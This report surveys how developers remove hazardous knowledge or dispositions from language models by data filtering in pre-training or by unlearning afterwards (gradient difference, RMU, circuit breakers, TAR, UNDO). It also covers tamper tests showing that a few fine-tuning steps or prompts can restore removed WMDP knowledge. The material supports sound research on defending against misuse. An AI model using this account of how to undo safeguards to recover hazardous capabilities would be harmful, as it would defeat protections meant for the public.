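# Building properties into a language model during pre-training or correcting them afterwards

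## How language models are trained and when a property can be added

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions become good. Developers usually want more from a model than good predictions. They may want it to lack knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, to refuse dangerous requests, to avoid reciting the books and web pages it trained on, or to lose all trace of a document when the owner asks. They can try to build in such a property while the model is first learning from text, or they can train an ordinary model and change it afterwards. Researchers disagree about which works better, and much of the disagreement concerns what each stage of training does.

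### Next-token prediction and loss

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training measures the error in these probabilities with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

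$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. The loss is 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred, and 12.4 if the model spreads its probability evenly over all 250,624 tokens. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss, and applies it. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 of these steps, each on about 34 million tokens.

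This procedure does not mark any part of the text as more desirable than the rest. Spelling, French verbs, organic chemistry and the way people argue online all help to predict some of the text, so learning any of them lowers the loss. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pre-training gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

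Researchers also use loss to measure what a model can do. Rathi and Radford wanted models that were bad at medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous skills, and good at everything else. Medicine was their forget domain, which is what the model should not be able to do. The retain domain is everything it should still do as well as before. They measured loss separately on medical articles, biology articles and papers from unrelated fields. Success would mean a high loss on medicine and an ordinary loss elsewhere. If a method works by altering the loss on certain tokens during training, a test based on loss overstates how well the method works, so they also gave their largest models exam questions and open-ended questions.

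A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it into a difference in training compute. They estimate how much compute an ordinary model needs to reach the altered model's loss, as a fraction of the usual training compute. For example, if an ordinary model matches the altered model's loss on medical text with a hundredth of the usual compute, the compute ratio is 0.01 and its inverse, the compute slowdown, is 100.

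### Pre-training, midtraining and post-training

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The developer starts with untrained parameters and trains them to predict the next token in a very large corpus of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. The K2-Horizon flagship was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion. This stage gives a model its command of language and most of its knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as in an exam paper.

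Because pre-training takes most of the computing budget, the K2 Team first ran small-scale experiments to make its main decisions, including the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the mix of data. Any property that depends on the contents of the pre-training corpus should also be decided at this stage.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. The K2-Horizon flagship was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. During this stage, the K2 Team also increased how much text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Olmo 3's midtraining used only 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 or 100 billion to train the models to handle long documents.

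The stage is also called annealing, after the gradual lowering of the learning rate that often accompanies it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses that name for training on the last 50 billion of its 550 billion tokens. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the stage has no standard definition and offers its own. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparable sequence entirely as pre-training: 10 trillion tokens of general text, 1 trillion from the same corpus at a stricter quality threshold, and 0.9 trillion to lengthen the context. A safeguard added in the last tenth of the tokens may not act like one present from the start, so when a paper places a safeguard "in pre-training", it is worth checking at what point it was added.

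Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the next-token objective but trains on demonstrations, typically requests paired with good answers. Refusal training often works this way, pairing dangerous requests with answers that decline them. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through these three steps in that order. The K2 Team instead trained five specialist versions of the flagship by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. That last step alone used over three times as much text as Olmo 3's midtraining, so a stage's name indicates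 its order and purpose but is a poor guide to its size.

### Absence, disposition and traceability

The properties that developers ask for are of three kinds, and a method that works for one may do nothing for another.

Absence means that a model's parameters do not contain some piece of knowledge, such as how to speak French. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but some of the English sentences contained scraps of French, and that was enough for people to coax basic French out of the model. If a user pastes a French grammar into the conversation, the knowledge comes from outside the model and does not change what its parameters contain.

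Disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way. An assistant asked to write a threatening letter to a neighbour declines, although it knows plenty about both letters and threats. A model that knows no chemistry, by contrast, might agree to help with an explosive and then produce nonsense. O'Brien and colleagues draw much the same distinction between knowledge and propensities. They describe knowledge as precise and drawn from a small subset of the training documents, whereas propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, do not require precise knowledge.

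Traceability concerns the link between a model and particular pieces of its training text. It has two parts, recitation and removal. Models can memorise training text, meaning that they store it in a form they can reproduce word for word, and a developer may want to prevent this. For removal, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give the example of a newspaper that demands the withdrawal of an investigative article about a company's environmental violations. After the removal, the model should no longer reproduce distinctive passages from the article or details that only this article reported, such as the names of whistleblowers inside the company. It should still know what environmental regulation is, because many other training documents cover it.

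The standard for removal is a model trained on everything except the article. Exact unlearning meets this standard exactly, and it usually requires retraining from scratch because, in ordinary training, every document adjusts the same parameters. The trained model therefore has no identifiable part that belongs only to the article and that a developer could delete.

### What "filtering" and "unlearnability" mean

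In this report, filtering means removing documents or tokens from the training data before the model learns from them. The term does not cover the filters that companies run on user inputs to a deployed model and on its outputs, which leave the model itself unchanged.

"Unlearnability" is more troublesome because it has two meanings. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use it to describe *un-learnable* data, which an owner has altered imperceptibly before release so that models trained on it learn little that is useful. The word can also mean *unlearn-able*, which describes a trained model or the data inside one. Ghosal and colleagues call a model natively unlearnable when its structure lets a developer remove a source without further adjusting the weights.

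Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. In this report, unlearnability means how easily a developer can remove given training data from a finished model. Two papers discuss this kind of unlearnability in different terms. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) examines how the way a model learns a fact affects the difficulty of removing it later, and *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) uses the term "unlearning readiness". *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) uses the word in a different sense, for practice problems that a model fails to learn during reinforcement learning. Data that an owner has altered is called unlearnable data.

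### The case for building in

Supporters of building properties in during pre-training first argue that some prompt may get dangerous knowledge out of a model trained to withhold it, but no prompt can get it out of a model that never learned it. Rathi and Radford describe correcting a model afterwards as a cat-and-mouse game, in which developers add a safeguard to a model that still has the capability and attackers find a new way around it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study by Jain and others that likens the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

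This rests on a broader view of what later training does. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, while post-training teaches it which of its many styles and formats to use with people. Critics have objected that on many tasks a model goes on improving through a good deal of post-training, which would be odd if the ability had been there all along. Part of the trouble was that nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They take the complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$ to be the length of the shortest program that reaches that level, and then ask how long the program must be if it may use a model's weights $\theta$ for free. The saving is the information that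 the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

On this reading, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available. The short program can be a prompt or a small set of fine-tuning examples. By the same definition, if the weights hold almost no information about a subject, a prompt that restores the skill must contain the missing information, and someone who can write that prompt has little need for the model's knowledge of the subject.

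It is defensible to say that later training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, but not that this is all it can do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strongest position, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pre-training never supplied, which goes too far as a general rule. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning with sparse rewards stays within the limits of the base model, but a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether later training can add a capability depends on whether the base model ever reaches a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and on whether it can carry out the separate steps when it does not have to combine them.

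The point about prompts does not apply to someone who trains an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on the missing text. Only experiments can determine a safeguard's tamper resistance, which is how much of this training it takes to restore what the safeguard removed.

### The case for correcting later

The opposing case begins with the fact that a developer chooses the pre-training data before anyone has used the model. Ai2's reasons for unlearning include people invoking a right to be forgotten, material that turns out to be sensitive or wrong, and unsafe behaviours "uncovered in the wild", much of which comes to light only after release. Small trial runs are of limited help because small models may not show the hazard at all. Rathi and Radford worked on medicine because they could not afford to train models big enough to display dangerous capabilities. A developer can prepare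 for some later requests with the method in *Ready2Unlearn*, which readies a model during training for the removal of data that seems especially likely to be withdrawn, but someone still has to guess which data that is.

Repeating pre-training is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pre-training and midtraining took about 47 of those days, and post-training took nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Repeating the 47 days for one newspaper article would be impractical. The superficial alignment hypothesis is usually used to argue for building properties in during pre-training, but it also supports adding them afterwards. If post-training is shallow, it is also cheap, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite earlier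 work in which a thousand examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions capably.

The remaining argument is that a model may need to know about harm in order to avoid it. An assistant trained without any description of a pension scam would have trouble noticing that a user wants help with one. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, report the concern that removing all harmful content leaves models unable to understand it and so more willing to comply with harmful requests. They add that introducing a safety measure before the model has learned basic linguistic structure might hold back its general abilities. They weigh this against the familiar risk of starting too late, which is that later fine-tuning easily removes the safeguard.

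O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models need to understand harm where propensities are concerned, but that this need does not extend to precise scientific knowledge. This conjecture would explain how both sides could be right. A model may need examples of cruelty to recognise and decline a cruel request, but have no comparable need for the laboratory details of a pathogen.

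## Correcting a finished model and testing whether the correction holds

Most corrections to a finished model start with two small collections of text, a forget set drawn from the forget domain and a retain set drawn from the retain domain. The developer trains the model to perform worse on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They ask about knowledge closely related to the dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To check whether a correction has damaged a model's other abilities, researchers mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice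 exam on 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten.

### How the main corrections work

Refusal training can use preference tuning, commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), with a refusal as the better answer to each dangerous question and a real answer as the worse one. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used DPO in this way on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with questions that GPT-4 wrote from the WMDP source documents. Zephyr's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, and its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 49.7%.

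Unlearning by gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, moving each parameter in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss has no upper limit, so the rule keeps changing the model even after it has forgotten enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* that the updates also change parameters on which harmless skills depend. Developers therefore usually minimise $-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where the constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects the retain set. This is called gradient difference.

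Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts inside the network. As text passes through a model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers read. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations at a chosen layer, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the objective in essentially this form:

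$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{forget}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{retain}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x) - M_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

$M_{\text{new}}$ and $M_{\text{old}}$ are the activations of the model in training and of a frozen copy, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. An earlier version of the method, which Li, Pan and colleagues called CUT, used a less arbitrary direction. They told the model that it was a novice at some hazardous topic, then that it was an expert, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Training adjusted only three layers. Zephyr's biology score dropped from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its MMLU score fell by 1.5 points. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer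 security, the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

Circuit breaking also changes activations, but it starts from the harmful answer instead of the dangerous subject. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built a training set of harmful replies, for some models with the requests removed so that existing refusals would not get in the way. Their loss on these replies is the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones:

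$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(M_{\text{new}}(x),\,M_{\text{old}}(x))\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so training only has to move them away from where they were, whereas RMU moves them to one particular place. A retain term preserves the model's behavior in ordinary conversation. Its weight rises from zero during training, while the weight on rerouting falls by half. If the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations shift away from those that would have continued the text, and the output becomes incoherent. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, none of which involved retraining the corrected model. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

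Retraining is the threat that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set out to meet. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains the model against simulated attackers:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as circuit breaking.
2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the hazardous material, as an attacker would.
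3. It measures how much of the unwanted ability the attacked copy has regained.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, then returns to the second step with another attack.

In symbols, the developer looks for parameters that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

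where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the measurement on the attacked copy and the two $\lambda$s are weights. Calculating how each original parameter affects the end of a long attack may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift and applies the correction found at the attacked copy directly to the original. The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a good deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's error large, it learned to make the error explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning an even spread of probability over possible next tokens, eventually held the attacker back along the whole simulated attack. Against a suite of up to 26 test attacks, they report resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

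### Tests that separate removal from suppression

A low score straight after a correction has two possible explanations. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still sit in the weights while the model has stopped using it. Forget and retain scores cannot tell these apart, but they do show whether a correction works at all under normal use. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine them into one number:

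$$S = \frac{(\text{fall in WMDP score}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{original WMDP score}) - (\text{score from guessing})}$$

The combined score is 1 for a perfect correction and 0 for an unchanged model. Circuit breaking lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's WMDP biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and its general ability by about 0.01, which gives a combined score of $(0.44-0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96. TAR lowered the WMDP score almost as far, to 0.28, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so its combined score was only 0.09.

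Loss gives a finer measure than exam answers, and the compute ratio expresses it as training effort. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, calculate the ratio by training an ordinary model on all the data and fitting a curve $L_i(s)$ to its loss on dataset $i$ after $s$ training steps. Read backwards, the curve shows at what step the ordinary model had any given loss. The compute ratio of an altered model $M$ is then

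$$\text{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\bigl(\ell(M, D_i)\bigr)}{L_i^{-1}\bigl(\ell(M_{\text{ordinary}}, D_i)\bigr)}$$

where $\ell$ is the final loss of the model in question. An ideal correction would have a ratio of 1 on everything the model should keep and 0 on everything it should lose.

For an invented example, suppose that an ordinary model's loss on chemistry text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, and that unlearning raises the loss by 10%. Then $r^{-0.05} = 1.1$, so the ratio $r$ is $1.1^{-20}$, or about 0.15. The altered model predicts chemistry text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, a slowdown of 6.7 times. Because the exponent is so small, a modest change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute, and a 20% higher loss would mean a slowdown of about 38 times.

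Such a figure does not measure how much training an attack would need, because an attacker starts from a model that already handles language well and needs to train it only on the missing subject. Roland and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio after fine-tuning each model on a fixed sample from the forget domain, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for the presence of the knowledge itself. They ask what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have the same weights after unlearning, apart from random variation. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights, the two should share no information:

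$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Researchers cannot directly measure how much unlearned information remains in a large model, so they estimate it. They take a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths and test it on the rest. The retraining cannot teach the model the held-out facts, so if it starts answering questions about them correctly, the unlearning must have left that information in the model.

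Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its retain accuracy. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping items. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining with the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pre-training, this rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much, since retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years when they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%.

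Results differed for facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned invented names and birth dates into the model and then unlearned them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to be careful with the many unlearning benchmarks that insert fictional facts by fine-tuning, because success there may not carry over to what a model learned in pre-training.

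A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it cannot be used for a skill such as programming.

Benign fine-tuning tests a more common situation, because people who download a model often train it further for their own purposes. Łucki and colleagues found that ten examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge were enough to bring an RMU model back to 61.6% on WMDP biology and the refusal-trained model to 57.0%, against 64.4% for the untouched original. With 1,000 such examples, both recovered fully. The researchers also brought the RMU model back to 64.7% without changing its weights, which is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still there. RMU lowered MMLU scores far less than refusal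 training did, and a probe of its intermediate layers recovered almost nothing, but its effect did not last longer.

A model may relearn slowly only because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Change Is Damage* that, with existing defences, general ability is checked only before any further training, so this problem cannot be detected. They also check whether the defended model can still learn a new, harmless task.

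The last test compares the corrected model with one that never saw the data. Any capable model can learn virology from enough virology papers, so the number of fine-tuning steps needed to relearn it means little without this baseline. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small models of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, with Korean as the domain to be forgotten, and trained others on English alone. They then adjusted a bilingual model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of an English-only model on both Korean and English text. The unlearning looked successful from the model's behaviour, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the adjusted one learned it much faster.

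Even the baseline, a model trained entirely without the relevant dataset, may not resist retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which such a model recovers in a single training step.

### How the corrections fare under tampering

Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against the same set of attacks. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Five attacks used prompts, and six altered the model's weights or activations. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. These are the scores for the best version of each method explained above.

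| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

All four held up reasonably well against prompts. Tampering restored more than 30 points for every method that left the model usable, and a single fine-tuning step restored over 25 for six of the eight. TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks gained more than ten points against it. But the TAR model could hardly hold a conversation, as its MT-Bench score shows, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of that damage.

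The tampering results also matter for closed models, because a developer can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack.

Li, Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to how gradient-based unlearning raises the loss. The easiest way to do so is often to turn parameters that previously did little into suppressors. The original knowledge stays intact, and almost any further training disrupts the suppression. Their method blocks changes to parameters that were not contributing to the hazardous output, so that training has to change those that were. On Qwen2.5-3B, retraining on a fifth of the forget set raised the WMDP scores of a model unlearned with this method from 30.9% to 31.5% for biology and from 29.8% to 31.0% for cybersecurity.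 The scores of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 36.7% to 42.3% for biology and from 37.4% to 45.1% for cybersecurity.

These are among the best post-hoc figures of 2026, but much of the result may be due to an earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, whose loss function the new method uses. The earlier method did nearly as well in the same test, at 32.3% and 31.5% after retraining.

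Like TAR, the method of Li, Tao and colleagues uses simulated attacks. It applies each attack to both the defended model and a reference copy, then penalises only the differences between them, so the defended model can still change in the ways any model would. Across their tests, this lowered relearning by 29 to 30 points under harmful fine-tuning, depending on which of the paper's two averages is used, and by 9.9 points under benign fine-tuning. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. One of their two benchmarks tests facts about fictional authors that the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning, the sort of knowledge that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

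Defences against tampering have tended to prove weaker in outside tests than their developers claimed. *TamperBench* (2026), which runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, cites a finding that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that attackers have consistently undone state-of-the-art methods within dozens of steps. It suggests that the same algorithms might work better if developers ran them for longer, or during pre-training.

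Some evidence now supports the suggestion about pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mixed plain gradient ascent on medical text into pre-training on a corpus without medicine. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss as they did when the developer had only filtered the data. The models also resisted attack better than models put through unlearning after pre-training. Gradient ascent is about the crudest method available, so its poor record on finished models may be due in good part to when developers apply it.

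### Why toxic language may need a different objective

Most of these experiments concern knowledge. Atil and colleagues doubt that the same loss functions suit a disposition such as toxicity. In their tests, a loss function designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxic output by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for one designed for toxicity.

Their explanation rests on where each property sits in the network. Earlier studies found that models retrieve facts through fairly specific layers and word positions, which post-training leaves largely in place. To look for toxicity, Atil and colleagues trained a simple classifier at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B to find the direction that best separates toxic from harmless text. The direction changed from layer to layer, and most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Scrambling one layer therefore leaves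 toxicity represented elsewhere. Their own objective works on nine layers at once and penalises the part of the activations that lies along each layer's toxic direction $w^i$:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{toxic}}\Bigl[\sum_{i} \bigl(M^i_{\text{new}}(x)\cdot w^i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Nonsense is an acceptable reply to a question about a pathogen, but a model should still respond sensibly to an insult. Its activations therefore have to remain useful after the toxic part is removed.

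The evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The toxicity objective scored 0.09 higher than the unmodified model on Llama, and only 0.02 or 0.03 higher on the other three, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with retained ability. The companion method for knowledge beat RMU on three models but scored zero on Llama.

### Unlearning first, then distilling into a fresh network

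The other half of the Korean experiment points to a way around the problem. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. Its outputs matched that model's as closely as the adjusted bilingual model's did, but it learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen any. Training a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs is mostly not passed on.

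In practice nobody has a perfect model to copy, so the teacher has to be an unlearned one. Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly on text it should forget. With all three, distillation made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after perfect data filtering. The quality of the teacher mattered. In one test, the model was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the operations it should retain, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

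Training a fresh network from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damage mixes the weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which discards them, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. More damage increased the model's resistance but took more compute to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

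That is less compute than retraining, but still a lot. If the same proportion held for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose pre-training and midtraining took 47 days, UNDO would take 28 to 38 days. The results on real hazardous knowledge are also weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material in every configuration, but MMLU fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they could use only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training corpus. Nobody has yet shown that more distillation would close the gap. The method looks most attractive to developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one for everyday use, because they would only need to add the unlearning step.

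### What late correction does well

Ordinary unlearning takes very little training by comparison. Che and colleagues used 1,600 forget examples of at most 512 tokens and up to as many retain examples, so each method had at most about 1.6 million distinct tokens to learn from, against trillions in pre-training. A developer who learns of a new hazard after release can gather some papers on the subject and soon have a corrected model. The examples need not cover everything, since Li, Pan and colleagues lowered WMDP scores without training on any WMDP questions, and the effect carried over to 122 sensitive questions they had kept private.

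Fragility under fine-tuning also matters much less when outsiders have no access to the weights. If people can reach a model only through a company's servers, the attacks that matter are prompts, and the better methods resist those well. Many companies let customers fine-tune such models, which could restore the removed knowledge, but the company still holds the weights and can correct the model again before serving it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method, K-FADE, that makes this second correction simpler. K-FADE survives full fine-tuning no better than earlier methods, but the developer can save the change it made to the weights and reapply it after the customer's fine-tuning.

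Correcting a model after training also lets a developer make exceptions for some users. Li, Pan and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and serving the original to security professionals and virologists, who have good reasons to want knowledge that should be withheld from everyone else. A developer who has already published the weights can't correct the copies people have downloaded or restrict who uses them.

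## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Nobody can correct a model once it is published, so its developer has good reason to keep hazardous material out of the training data. Most leading developers already do some filtering for safety, as Rathi and Radford note, but it is often fairly basic. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details before pre-training, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Removing dangerous scientific knowledge is harder because it is mixed in with ordinary science that the model should learn.

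The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the forget domain.
2. Collect examples of text inside and outside it.
3. Train a classifier, usually a much smaller model, to tell the two apart.
4. Choose the score above which a document must go.
5. Replace the removed documents with others.
6. Pre-train the model on the result.
7. Test whether it lacks the unwanted knowledge and what else it has lost.

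### Choosing a target and finding examples

O'Brien and colleagues targeted the biology that WMDP tests. Rathi and Radford chose medicine, using the topics in medical exams as their main guide to what counts. Their definition included diagnosis, drugs, human physiology and virology, but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

How well filtering works seems to depend on how broad the target is. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering has given durable results when developers removed whole fields of science or engineering, but not when they targeted narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity, since both rely on much of the same knowledge.

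*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection, which is that these techniques can suppress any information someone considers unwanted. For example, a censor could use a keyword list to remove a historical event or a classifier to remove a viewpoint. Anyone who filters a public dataset also influences the models that other developers train on it, possibly without those developers knowing. Outsiders could check for abuse if developers published what they filter, but O'Brien and colleagues report that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering said precisely what or how much they had removed.

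Training the classifier requires labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers on hazardous biology and 66,360 on general biology, both sets from the makers of WMDP. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same material in a lecture or a news story, so they had a small language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents.

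Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless examples by answering ordinary biology and chemistry questions, and a version of the model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

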